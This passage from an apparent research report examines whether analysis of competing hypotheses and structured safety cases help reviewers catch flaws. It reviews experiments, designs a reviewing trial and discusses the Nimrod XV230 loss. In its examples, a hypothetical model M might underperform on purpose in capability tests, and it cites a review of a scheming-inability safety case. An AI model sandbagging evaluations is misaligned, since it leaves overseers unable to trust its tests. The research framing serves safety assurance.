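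Cheikes and colleagues then tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. Their 24 participants worked for a large research company, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. Participants had to explain a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. A crew member might have rammed the powder into the gun too hard, static electricity might have set it off, or the gun captain might have planted a device. Participants received 60 items of evidence in four batches of 15, and after each batch they divided 100 points among the three explanations.

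Twelve participants, chosen at random, completed an ACH tutorial and filled in the table as they read. The other 12 just read, then rated the evidence at the end. The researchers measured bias as the correlation between participants' confidence in an explanation and how favourably they rated the next batch of evidence for it. A correlation of zero would mean participants' current opinions did not affect their ratings.

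| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
| No analysis experience | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias only in participants without analysis experience. Across all 24 participants, the correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, a difference that was not significant. ACH also did not make participants more willing to abandon their first choice.

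Even the benefit for novices is uncertain, because the correlation of 0.77 comes from five people. Each person gave nine pairs of ratings, and the significance test treats these as 45 separate observations, which makes the result look firmer than it is. A 2008 paper by Lehner, Adelman and colleagues with the same title reports the same experiment, so it isn't a second confirmation.

The study also found that when people who didn't use ACH misread neutral evidence, they usually took it as support for a hypothesis (61 of 78 errors). ACH users misread neutral evidence at least as often, but their errors were split almost evenly between seeing it as support (53 of 101) and seeing it as evidence against a hypothesis. ACH seems to have made people less inclined to treat neutral evidence as support, but no better at recognising that it was neutral.

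### Software and groups

Pirolli, Good and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of a Computer Support Tool for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, gave 25 students at the US Naval Postgraduate School two intelligence cases to analyse. Twelve used ACH software and 13 did ACH on paper. The two groups considered similar numbers of hypotheses and similar amounts of evidence, but the software users found the work less demanding. Since everyone used ACH, the experiment can't show whether ACH helps.

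Both groups of students thought ACH could help analysts, rating its potential at 4.1 out of 5. Pirolli and colleagues also describe a trial at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which six naval reservists solved one problem in their usual way and another with the software. They considered more hypotheses with the software and expected it to improve their reports. These findings are mostly evidence of approval, although the larger number of hypotheses is a real but tiny result in ACH's favour.

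Heuer recommends working in groups, at least for thinking up hypotheses. Convertino and colleagues (2008) tested group work with nine teams of three students, who shared ACH tables over a network. Pirolli (2006), in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, reports that teams whose members started with different opinions showed less confirmation bias than teams whose members agreed. But the mixed teams did no better than people who used the software alone. Pirolli suspects that the effort of collaborating cancelled out the benefit. Again, nobody worked without ACH, so the results can't show whether ACH itself reduces bias, but they are useful for choosing group members, since three like-minded reviewers may be worse than one.

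In another small experiment, Kretz and colleagues compared ACH with two other techniques among 27 junior engineers. ACH users did not consistently generate more hypotheses, or choose better-supported ones, than users of the other techniques (described in Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019, *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*).

### Fifty British analysts

The best-known test used 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, most of them fairly new to the job. Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned half to take a half-day ACH course first and then use the method in the experiment. The other half took the course afterwards and could work however they liked during the experiment.

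Each analyst read about a captured man who belonged to one of four fictional tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 characteristics (such as speaking a certain language) were in each tribe, and which of these characteristics the man had. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives him a 46 per cent chance of being a Conda, 31 per cent a Dengo, 15 per cent a Bango and 8 per cent an Acanda.

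| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the right tribe as likeliest | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The four probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but both groups' totals were far higher. The ACH group did somewhat worse on error and on the total, but neither difference was statistically significant. Mandel and colleagues also checked whether ACH helped people rank the tribes, which its defenders might say is its real purpose, and found no significant difference.

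The last row of the table is the best result for ACH in any of these experiments. Analysts who used it were much better at recognising which characteristics helped to identify the tribe, so rating every item against every hypothesis seems to work as Heuer intended. But this benefit did not carry over to identifying the tribes. Analysts who judged usefulness well were also more accurate about the tribes in the group that did not use ACH, but not in the ACH group. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that the scoring rule caused this by discarding much of what analysts learn from filling in the table.

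The task put ACH at a disadvantage because it depended on base rates (the tribes' shares of the population), which aren't part of the ACH method. An analyst who weighed all 12 characteristics perfectly but left out the base rates would put Acanda slightly ahead of Conda, by 36 to 33 per cent. Dhami and colleagues found that only three of the 25 ACH users took base rates into account, compared with 13 of the 25 others. This gap in the method has little to do with confirmation bias.

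Dhami and colleagues examined the same 50 analysts' written work. All 25 ACH users drew the table, and 16 of the other analysts drew it or something close to it without being prompted. But only five of the ACH users followed the instruction to judge hypotheses by inconsistent evidence alone, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The example about M shows that ignoring this instruction may have been wise. Because most ACH users ignored it, the experiment tested the method as analysts use it after half a day's training, rather than as the manual describes it.

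Few of the untrained analysts showed the bias that ACH targets. Of the 20 whose method Dhami and colleagues could classify, four counted only supporting evidence and 16 weighed both sides. ACH did encourage analysts to check how far their conclusions depended on particular assumptions. Fifteen of the 25 ACH users did this, compared with one of the 25 others.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

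Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the analysts' answers by arithmetic alone. If an analyst gives four tribes probabilities of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total is 120. Subtracting 5 points from each gives 15, 25, 35 and 25, the closest set that adds up to 100. This recalibration cut the average error from 23 points to 15, or by 35 per cent, and nearly erased the difference between the two groups. Averaging all 50 recalibrated answers cut the error to 9 points, a total reduction of 61 per cent. Most of the gain from averaging came from combining three analysts' answers.

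These figures are less impressive than they look. An analyst who simply gave every tribe 25 per cent would have had an average error of 13.5 points, better than the typical recalibrated analyst. One who repeated each tribe's share of the population would have been off by 9.5 points, about the same as the combined judgments of all 50 analysts. Mandel and colleagues note that averaging random answers reduces error by a similar amount. But averaging the real answers also steadily improved the ranking of the tribes, which doesn't happen with random ones, so the analysts' judgments did contain some information.

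Reviewers of a safety argument could average their confidence in a claim in the same way, but averaging can hide an objection. Suppose two reviewers are 90 per cent sure that M lacks the ability, and a third is only 20 per cent sure because they noticed that the step from low scores to inability is weak. The third reviewer's reason is more useful than the average of 67 per cent, and the others need to hear it before anyone combines the numbers.

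### More realistic cases

Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the UK Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence agencies. Seven people from British intelligence and 39 staff and students from King's College London assessed a disguised scenario drawn from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons, either with or without ACH. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias, or on whether the order of the information swayed people. With only 46 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Whitesmith's later book, *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis* (2020), concludes that the training has no proven ability to reduce these biases. Its chapter *Predicting Serial Position Effects* adds that no compelling evidence shows confirmation bias working differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere, which is some reason to think these results apply to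 other reviewers too.

Maegherman and colleagues (2020) tested ACH in a criminal law setting. They gave 191 law students a case against a suspect and let them choose what further evidence to collect. One group had learned ACH and the other had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that might clear the suspect than ones that might incriminate the suspect, and they rated the suspect's guilt similarly. Neither group showed much confirmation bias, so there was little for ACH to reduce. Only about a third of the students who had learned ACH reported using its table.

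Two further experiments used members of the public in Canada. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier one by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, in which people judged hypotheses before and after using ACH. After using it, their probabilities were less coherent and the average of their answers was less accurate. ACH users also tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate pieces of evidence. A reviewer would make the same mistake by giving M's test logs and a summary of those logs separate rows.

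In their own experiment, Karvetski and Mandel made the evidence vaguer, as it usually is in real investigations. The 227 participants, all with university degrees, had to decide whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Background checks used words like "likely", and informants were rated for reliability. No one could know the right answers, so the researchers checked whether each participant's judgments were consistent with each other and with that person's own reading of the evidence. ACH users did no better than people who used no technique.

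A later experiment is especially relevant to structured formats because it varied only the layout. Researchers gave 161 staff and students at a British university problems with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. Some saw the standard ACH table, some saw the same table with hypotheses in rows instead of columns, and some read a paragraph about each hypothesis. In one problem, counting only the supporting evidence would lead to one answer, and counting the contrary evidence, with or without the supporting evidence, would lead to the other.

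Most people who saw the ACH table or the paragraphs gave the answer that comes from counting support alone, but most who saw the sideways table did not. The researchers suggest that it is easier to read all the evidence about one hypothesis across a row than down a column. That explanation is a guess, and the finding depends on a single problem, but it does suggest that putting evidence in a table isn't enough unless the layout makes the right comparison easy. Reviewers may need one layout for asking what a test result shows and another for deciding which explanation to believe.

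The same researchers gave similar problems, all in the standard ACH layout, to 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. About two thirds weighed evidence on both sides, and 19 per cent counted only supporting evidence. The other 15 per cent counted only contrary evidence, as ACH's scoring rule requires. This last group, only nine people, were the least likely to change their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed.

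*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), by Wilcox and Mandel, covers seven articles on six experiments. It concludes that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm, though some parts might help. Mandel is an author of four of the seven articles, so the review isn't fully independent. But Whitesmith, Maegherman's group and Cheikes's group, who had no part in that work, didn't find a reliable benefit either.

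### What defenders say

One defence of ACH is that half a day of training is too little. No good experiment has compared short ACH training with long. Mandel and colleagues mention a study with extra training (Wheaton, 2014) in which people who didn't use ACH were the most accurate, but they say it gives too little detail to interpret with any confidence. Short training can work for other methods. Dhami and colleagues cite an experiment in which one session of a video game with personal feedback reduced confirmation bias for at least two months. Karvetski and Mandel describe a brief course in Bayesian reasoning for intelligence analysts, after which the share who consistently chose the hypothesis they had just rated as more probable rose from 53 to 83 per cent. If ACH needs much longer training to show a benefit, that is a disadvantage, though the training might still be worth a specialist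 auditor's time.

Defenders also object that the tasks are artificial, since real analysts don't receive exact percentages and a truthful prisoner. Whitesmith's scenario and the graffiti cases partly answer this objection, because both used messier evidence and neither showed a benefit. Mandel and colleagues argue further that there is no reason to expect ACH to help with hard problems if it doesn't help with easy ones. The design of the tribe experiment weakens this argument. It listed all four hypotheses in advance, so it didn't test one of ACH's main purposes, which is to make people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. The only evidence on that comes from the six naval reservists, who thought of more hypotheses with ACH, and the 27 engineers, who didn't consistently do so.

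A reader who annotated the 2024 review on Hypothesis (2024), a website for public notes, suggested another explanation. Heuer's ideas may have spread so widely that analysts now avoid confirmation bias without using the table. This would fit the low rates of bias among British and Dutch analysts, but nobody has tested it. Even if it is right, the benefit came from Heuer's book rather than the procedure, which would not be a reason for an agency to require the table now.

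For outside review, the most important argument for ACH is that it leaves an audit trail. Heuer says the completed table shows how an analyst reached a conclusion and where two people disagree. Dhami and colleagues tested part of this by checking whether analysts' conclusions matched their own working. They matched for 16 of the 25 ACH users and for all 16 of the other analysts whose work allowed a comparison. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the rating scale consistently to all the evidence, compared with four of the nine others whom the researchers could check. The untrained analysts with readable working may have been more careful than the rest, which would make that group look better than it was. Still, an auditor who relied on the ACH tables would have misunderstood how nine of the 25 ACH users reached their conclusions.

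These experiments don't settle whether an ACH table helps someone else find mistakes, because none of them gave one person's table to a second person and counted the errors the second person found. It could help an auditor notice, for example, that an analyst's table points to one tribe while the conclusion names another. That is a real problem, and a fluent essay might have hidden it.

### Choosing an explanation and checking an argument

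The experiments mostly measured how well people weighed evidence and chose an explanation. In a safety case, by contrast, the author has already chosen the conclusion and selected the evidence, and the reviewer has to decide whether each step of the argument holds. If M can't break into a network, someone who used ACH to pick that explanation would be scored as correct even if they hadn't noticed that the test doesn't show it.

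ACH also helps with only some kinds of flaw. It suits the step from a test result to a claim about the model, because the reviewer can ask what else would have produced the same result. It is less useful when a word changes meaning partway through an argument, as "ability" does in the argument about M, or when safe parts don't add up to a safe whole, because those flaws lie in the links between claims, which an ACH table doesn't show. Murukannaiah and colleagues (2015) tried to add these links by including premises and critical questions in ACH. According to Dhami and colleagues, students who used the expanded version stated their assumptions more explicitly than students who used plain ACH, but the study had only 20 students, and it isn't clear that the additions made their conclusions more accurate.

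A reviewer could still use the row-by-row comparison without the scoring rule, writing down which other explanations would predict each test result. The British experiment gives some reason to expect this to help, since the ACH users there were much better at telling which evidence was useful. But they were given every relevant percentage and a complete list of tribes, while a reviewer of a safety case has neither the percentages nor a complete list of explanations. The safety case's author may never have mentioned that M could underperform on purpose, and a reviewer who doesn't think of it will have no column for it.

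## Has anyone tested whether assurance cases help reviewers?

No one seems to have published a trial that would settle this question, although there could be a small one in some conference proceedings. Such a trial would give some reviewers an assurance case and others an ordinary document with the same content, then count the flaws each group finds. Analysis of competing hypotheses has been tested in several randomised experiments, but research on safety cases, which Britain has required of offshore operators since 1992, consists mostly of argument and interviews.

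### The nearest experiments

The closest test comes from intelligence analysis. *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* (Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues, 2004) tested whether Toulmin's scheme of claims, data and warrants helped people evaluate and explain the arguments in two articles of about 2,000 words each. It helped with only one of the articles. Participants also had difficulty producing Toulmin structures, and their structures for the same article differed widely.

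These participants had to build the structure themselves, whereas the reviewer of a safety case is given one. Still, the variation suggests that the tree in a safety case is only one way to set out its argument, and that another author might have divided the same reasoning differently and exposed a different gap. The split between the two articles also suggests that the result of an experiment using a single document could depend on which document the researchers picked.

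Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, ran an experiment to test whether the notation used for a safety argument influences its structure. This matters if formats help by changing what authors write down, but it concerns authors rather than reviewers.

Software engineers have compared text with diagrams as a starting point for finding hazards, which is closer to a reviewer's work than answering comprehension questions. The results conflict. In one experiment, computer engineering students found more hazards when the requirements came as process diagrams than as text. In another, people found more hazards with written descriptions of how someone could misuse the system than with diagrams. Both experiments measured how well people found hazards in a system, which is a different task from finding flaws in an argument that the hazards are under control.

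### What the field says about its own evidence

The main study of whether assurance cases work is a NASA report, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017). It drew only on interviews and existing literature, which, according to Habli and colleagues, included very little systematic empirical work. Rinehart and colleagues extracted seven claims about assurance cases:

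- they succeed where they are suitable
- they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone
- they allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did
- they organise information more effectively
- they meet the challenges of modern certification
- they offer an efficient route to certification
- they are a practical and robust way to establish due diligence

None of these is the claim that reviewers find more flaws. The claims about comprehensiveness and organisation come closest, but a comprehensive, well-organised document can still contain a bad inference. The claim that assurance cases succeed where suitable is almost impossible to disprove unless someone specifies in advance where they are suitable.

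Habli and colleagues work at York, where GSN originated, so they have more reason than most to defend the method. They nevertheless call the evidence base "poor" and warn of a "crisis of legitimacy". They dismiss reports of successful big projects as little more than detailed anecdotes, since the projects differ too much to compare. They also acknowledge a credible rival view, that the money would do more good if engineers spent it on following detailed, prescriptive standards. (They add that weak evidence for safety cases doesn't show that safety cases don't work.)

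The evidence for standards that list required activities, the alternative to safety cases, is also weak. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway reported on a 2014 workshop about standards for safety-critical software and found little compelling evidence that these standards work. Aviation software has an excellent record, but the most careful teams might build safe software with or without a standard, and many systems aren't used enough to measure how often very rare failures occur. So the poor evidence for safety cases isn't a reason to go back to lists of required activities.

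Graydon and Holloway also distinguish several ways a standard could "work". It could help developers avoid particular mistakes, make them more competent, or catch faults before a system enters service. It could also give certifiers leverage, because an assessor who can withhold a certificate can demand a safer design. A safety case could work in any of these ways too. If a trial showed that reviewers find no more flaws in a safety case than in prose, regulators would lose one reason to require safety cases but might still want them for the leverage.

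### How a safety case is supposed to work

In *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, Graydon (2020) tried to turn the seven broad claims into testable hypotheses. Habli and colleagues quote the template, which is that a form of argument produces more or better value of some kind for some actor than an alternative does. For reviewing, the hypothesis might be that an outside reviewer detects more flaws with a GSN diagram than with prose that has the same content.

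Habli and colleagues find such hypotheses useful but incomplete. The template has no place for the type of system or the setting, and many small hypotheses don't together form an explanation. They call these hypotheses variance theories because each describes how one property varies with another. They also want process theories, which describe the steps by which a safety case changes what people do.

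Their example compares three ways of justifying aircraft software: a GSN safety case, a log showing that every hazard is tolerable, and the records that DO-178C requires. They hypothesise that the choice of document affects how well people understand the ways software failures contribute to hazards, and that better understanding leads to fewer safety events over five years. They consider it plausible that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make very little difference for the software in an ordinary wheel brake, but it might reduce safety events for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. If that is right, safety cases should help most with unfamiliar systems such as new AI models, and a trial that used only conventional engineering documents could miss the benefit.

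They also think it pointless to test safety cases against the hypothesis that they have no effect, because safety cases cost money and so at least take resources from something else. Researchers should instead compare rival theories, including some that are quite negative about safety cases. At least four theories are plausible for reviewing, and the data would look different under each.

| Possible effect of a structured layout | Flaws found | Sound steps flagged | Reviewer's confidence |
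|---|---|---|---|
| Claims sit beside their support, so mismatches stand out | More, mainly mismatches | No change | Higher, with good reason |
| Every visible link invites suspicion | More of every kind | More | Could go either way |
| The argument is easy to follow, and reviewers take that for soundness | Fewer | Fewer | Higher, without good reason |
| Finding one's way around takes time away from thinking | Fewer, especially in long documents | No change | Lower |

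An experiment that counted only the flaws found could not tell the top two rows apart, or the bottom two.

### Why nobody has run the trial

Habli and colleagues list several obstacles to testing safety cases. Few safety cases are public, companies can't share their data, funding is scarce and the research is slow and laborious. The biggest obstacle is cost, because assuring one system is already expensive and senior managers are unlikely to pay to do it twice so that researchers can compare the results. Habli and colleagues also don't want researchers to hold the setting constant, because they hope to learn, among other things, how a safety case interacts with its setting. They would prefer experiments in principle, but expect case studies in real companies to be more practical.

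These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon measure the effect of safety cases on accidents. They apply much less to a trial of reviewing, which doesn't require anyone to assure a system twice or wait five years for accidents. Researchers only have to write the same argument in two forms, and some of that work has already been done. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of automatic review, collected assurance cases in GSN and converted them by hand into structured prose where no public prose version was available.

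Results from air traffic arguments still might not carry over to arguments about model M, and the only way to address this is to include documents of both kinds.

### What practitioners report

Without trials, most of what the field knows comes from asking people. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) invited 45 people to be interviewed, and nine agreed. The nine had between six and 25 years' experience and included two assessors from a US federal agency that certifies systems. The researchers then asked them to rate the importance of the benefits and challenges that came up in the interviews, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

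| Benefit | People who raised it | Average importance |
|---|---|---|
| Communicates the safety argument | 7 of 9 | 3.86 |
| Gives developers a framework for thinking about safety | 3 of 9 | 3.86 |
| Covers new systems that have no regulations yet | 2 of 9 | 3.71 |
| Diagrams are easy to understand and engage with | 4 of 9 | 3.14 |

The differences between the top three mean very little. All four averages are possible with seven whole-number ratings but not with eight or nine, so it looks as if two people didn't complete the ratings. With seven raters, one person changing their rating by one point would account for the gap between 3.86 and 3.71.

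Catching errors in someone else's argument is not among the benefits. The closest remark came from a safety analyst and described a benefit to the author, which is that writing an argument down makes people notice their assumptions and ask whether they have evidence for them. One of the assessors valued the diagrams for giving an overview that "you can easily build in your brain", which may help reviewers but isn't the same as finding a flaw.

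Participants rated navigating and understanding large assurance cases, especially those presented as diagrams, as the most important challenge. Five of the nine recommended combining diagrams with text and tables. Some also worried that manufacturers are free to leave things out.

In a separate set of interviews from 2024, 19 practitioners described how they decide whether to trust an assurance case. Their main methods were peer review, looking for defeaters and going through checklists. They preferred these qualitative methods to numerical ones, and complained about extra work, poor guidance and results that were hard to interpret. All three main methods are procedures that a reviewer could apply to a prose report as easily as to a diagram. Hawkins (2025) similarly argues in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that better processes will improve safety cases more than new notations will.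 This is an expert's judgement, and nobody has tested it by comparing better processes with a change of layout.

Interviews like these are good evidence about what people do and what gets in their way. An assessor who says that a large diagram is hard to navigate is probably right, because people notice when they get lost. Interviews are much weaker evidence about causes. The two assessors in the study by Cheng and colleagues found cases easier to review when manufacturers had prepared them with commercial software. The software may have helped, but manufacturers who buy it may also be more careful in general. One in five of the people invited agreed to talk, and they may like safety cases more than those who didn't.

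### A trial that would answer the question

Graydon sketched several suitable experiments in the paper on symbolic logic. In one, volunteers would review an argument while researchers timed them and counted the formal fallacies they missed. In another, researchers would compare how quickly and how well people understand an argument in symbolic logic and an ordinary version of it, using readers from the same backgrounds as the real audience. In a third, many assessors would judge whether the evidence is sufficient. If their answers differed widely, at least some of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. Graydon wanted to compare symbolic logic with ordinary assurance arguments, but the same methods would work for comparing a diagram with prose.

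To test layout alone, researchers would randomly assign reviewers to read the same argument either as a GSN diagram or as prose that states every step in the diagram. A third group could read more natural prose, which leaves some steps implicit. Comparing the two prose groups would show how much of any benefit comes from stating every step.

Each document would contain ten planted flaws. About half should be mismatches between a claim and its support, which a diagram ought to expose, and the rest omissions and ambiguous words, which it probably won't. Each document also needs sound steps as controls, so that researchers can count false alarms. Real safety cases contain many flaws that nobody planted, so specialists would first have to check that the control steps are sound, with far more time than the reviewers get.

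Both groups should have the same instructions and the same time, perhaps two hours. The GSN group would need an introduction to the notation, so the prose group would need an introduction of the same length that doesn't teach them to look for flaws. Reviewers would write their objections in their own words, because a checklist of steps would show the prose group where to look. Someone would then copy the objections into a uniform list so that the scorers couldn't tell which version a reviewer had read.

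The same trial could also test a review procedure. The GSN standard offers four criteria for reviewing an argument, and *LLMs as Judges* describes one that asks reviewers to identify the claims and the evidence for each. A random half of each group could receive these criteria. Measuring their average effect would need no extra reviewers, provided that the criteria help about equally with both layouts.

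Suppose that reviewers of prose find 40 per cent of the flaws, and that a rise to 55 per cent would be worth paying for. The usual formula for the number of judgments in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24 + 0.2475)}{0.15^2} \approx 170$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two hit rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

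This doesn't mean that 17 reviewers with ten flaws each would be enough. The formula assumes independent judgments, and someone who finds one flaw is more likely to find the next. If the correlation between two judgments by the same reviewer is 0.2, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.2 = 2.8$$

That makes 476 judgments, or about 48 reviewers per group. With 20 planted flaws each, the trial would still need 41 reviewers per group, and no number of flaws could bring that below 34.

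The correlation of 0.2 is a reasonable guess. In the *BMJ* trial, the number of errors each reviewer found in one paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. It would have been about 1.4 if their judgments of each error had been independent. The extra spread implies a correlation of roughly 0.12, or somewhat more if some errors were much harder to find than others.

The size of the effect matters far more.

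| Hit rate with the diagram (40% with prose) | Independent judgments per group | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1,530 | 429 |
| 50% | 385 | 108 |
| 55% | 170 | 48 |
| 60% | 94 | 27 |

Forty-eight reviewers per group would be enough only to detect a change in the hit rate, and d′ is a better measure because it also accounts for false alarms. Suppose prose readers find 40 per cent of the flaws and flag 20 per cent of the sound steps, which gives them a d′ of 0.59. If diagram readers found 55 per cent of the flaws but flagged 32 per cent of the sound steps, their d′ would also be 0.59, whereas if they flagged only 20 per cent, it would be 0.97. Detecting that improvement would take about 110 reviewers per group, assuming ten sound steps each and the same correlation of 0.2. Fewer would be needed if the reviewers who find the most flaws also raise the most false alarms, because part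 of that variation cancels out in d′.

These numbers also don't account for differences between documents. If a diagram helps with one argument and not another, as the Toulmin scheme did, adding more readers of the same document won't reveal it. It would be better to divide the reviewers among four or five documents, including at least one long enough to test the complaint about large diagrams.

Two groups of 110 people working for two hours each would spend 440 hours reviewing, which is less than some single reviews take. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people spent about four person-months, well over 600 hours, on one safety case. Preparing the documents and scoring the answers would add to the work, but recruitment would probably be harder than either. If experts accepted at the rate Cheng and colleagues achieved for an interview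 of an hour or less, the researchers would have to invite 1,100 experts. Engineering students would be easier to find, and a trial with them could at least show whether the effect is large enough to justify asking the experts.

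## Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias, and does a search for objections correct it?

A trial of that kind might find that safety cases make reviewers worse at catching flaws. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued since 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias in both the people who write them and the people who check them. Leveson had advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people saw safety cases as the remedy. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) came out of that debate, and Leveson describes it as a paper against adopting a safety case regime in the United States.

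### From the author's task to the reviewer's verdict

Critics argue that someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to miss or discount other evidence. Laboratory work gives this some support, since US Army analysts tested in 1989 gave less weight to reports that contradicted their first choice. But most of the British and Dutch intelligence analysts in later experiments weighed both sides, so the bias may be smaller than critics assume. It could be larger among people who write safety cases, because their employers usually need the conclusion to be true. Hobbs says researchers have demonstrated that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, though no experiment could show that it is impossible.

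The finished document is then one-sided, as people who favour safety cases concede. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the working group that also maintains the GSN standard, says that assurance cases rarely argue both for and against their main claim.

Finally, Leveson (2014) wrote in *NYTimes*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, that reviewers suffer from the same confirmation bias as authors. Andrew Rae, who also took part in the thread, took this to mean that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries.

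This last step matters most to whether safety cases help reviewers, and it is mainly inference. The closest evidence is Emerson's trial, in which medical reviewers found fewer errors when the treatment appeared to work. The trial varied the reported result but not what the author had set out to prove. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same evidence about a model, under the heading "The model is safe" for one group and "The model has not been shown to be safe" for the other, and compare the flaws they found.

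It would also help to know whether the safety case biased the reviewer or the reviewer believed the system was safe before opening it, because rewriting the document would do little about a belief the reviewer already held.

Some assessors doubt that the effect exists, though they offer only informal impressions. Peter Ladkin asked in the same thread why it doesn't affect designated engineering representatives, who check civil aircraft designs for the American regulator and also rely on the manufacturer's evidence. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that submit the same case for the same equipment both to civil aviation authorities and under safety case rules, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors handled it.

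Instead of safety cases, Leveson prefers prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator lists what a company must do. Leveson argued that following a required process "is not subject to confirmation bias" because the company doesn't choose what to tell the regulator. That seems too strong, since a regulator could require the 40 tasks that M attempted, and the testers could still write poor prompts and see nothing wrong with a low score.

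### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Both sides of this debate discuss the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

BAE Systems finished the Nimrod aircraft's safety case in March 2005, after nearly four years and at a cost of more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they came to treat the safety case as paperwork.

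The inquiry's summary, quoted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire around the hot pipes, was in both groups. BAE Systems did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left this way, and the defence ministry's project team and representatives of QinetiQ, its adviser, were "lulled into a false sense of security". According to Army Technology, the project team's leader, Baber, later said the chance of such an explosion had been graded "improbable" and should have been graded higher.

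In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the customer signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. None of the staff who flew and maintained the aircraft had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

Nimrod is a good example of an author assuming the conclusion. It is a weaker example of a reviewer absorbing the author's framing, because the ministry accepted the work with little review or challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. H73 was also a listed hazard with no answer beside it, so a reviewer could have found it by going through the whole list, without having to spot a subtle flaw in reasoning.

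### The format or the organisation?

The inquiry mostly blamed people and organisations, criticising three BAE Systems managers and holding the ministry's project team substantially responsible. Haddon-Cave traced the loss to a chain of causes that began with poor design in the 1960s and included fuel leaks that people got used to, heavier use of ageing aircraft, and budget cuts. The inquiry's *XV230 Chapter 13* describes a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands that became much worse between 1998 and 2006.

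Haddon-Cave warned that the GSN format can become a self-fulfilling prophecy because the top goal already states that the system is safe. He had seen GSN diagrams that were yards long, and thought that such complexity gives false comfort. He also cited Tim Kelly, who helped develop GSN, on how colourful, hyperlinked diagrams can dazzle both makers and viewers into overconfidence.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable". He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the armed forces write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a safety case written with proper care would have prevented the accident.

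The organisation seems to have been a larger cause than the safety case format. The danger had existed for decades before BAE Systems began the safety case, so the lack of one had not protected anyone, and the work did at least list hazard H73. Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had also heard that auditors focused on paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. But one accident can't show that the format was not at fault. A document that has to conclude that a system is safe makes it easy to write down an assumption of safety, and *The Nimrod Review* could not compare XV230 with a similar fleet under other rules.

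*Probative Blindness* has a useful term for what happened. A safety activity is "probatively blind" if it gives people more confidence than its findings about real problems justify. The term applies to any safety work, so a prescribed test that everybody passes could be probatively blind, just as a safety case could.

### What defenders propose

Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, agrees that confirmation bias is important and says this is why Britain and Australia insist that a regulator rigorously challenge every offshore safety case. He calls the Nimrod safety case a seriously flawed model, and points out that Leveson gave no source for the claim that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson helped develop the British offshore regime and was the principal architect of Australia's regulator, so he is partly defending his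 own work. He cites a literature review that found good support for the idea that safety cases improve hazard identification, but he cites no measurement of how many errors a regulator's challenge catches.

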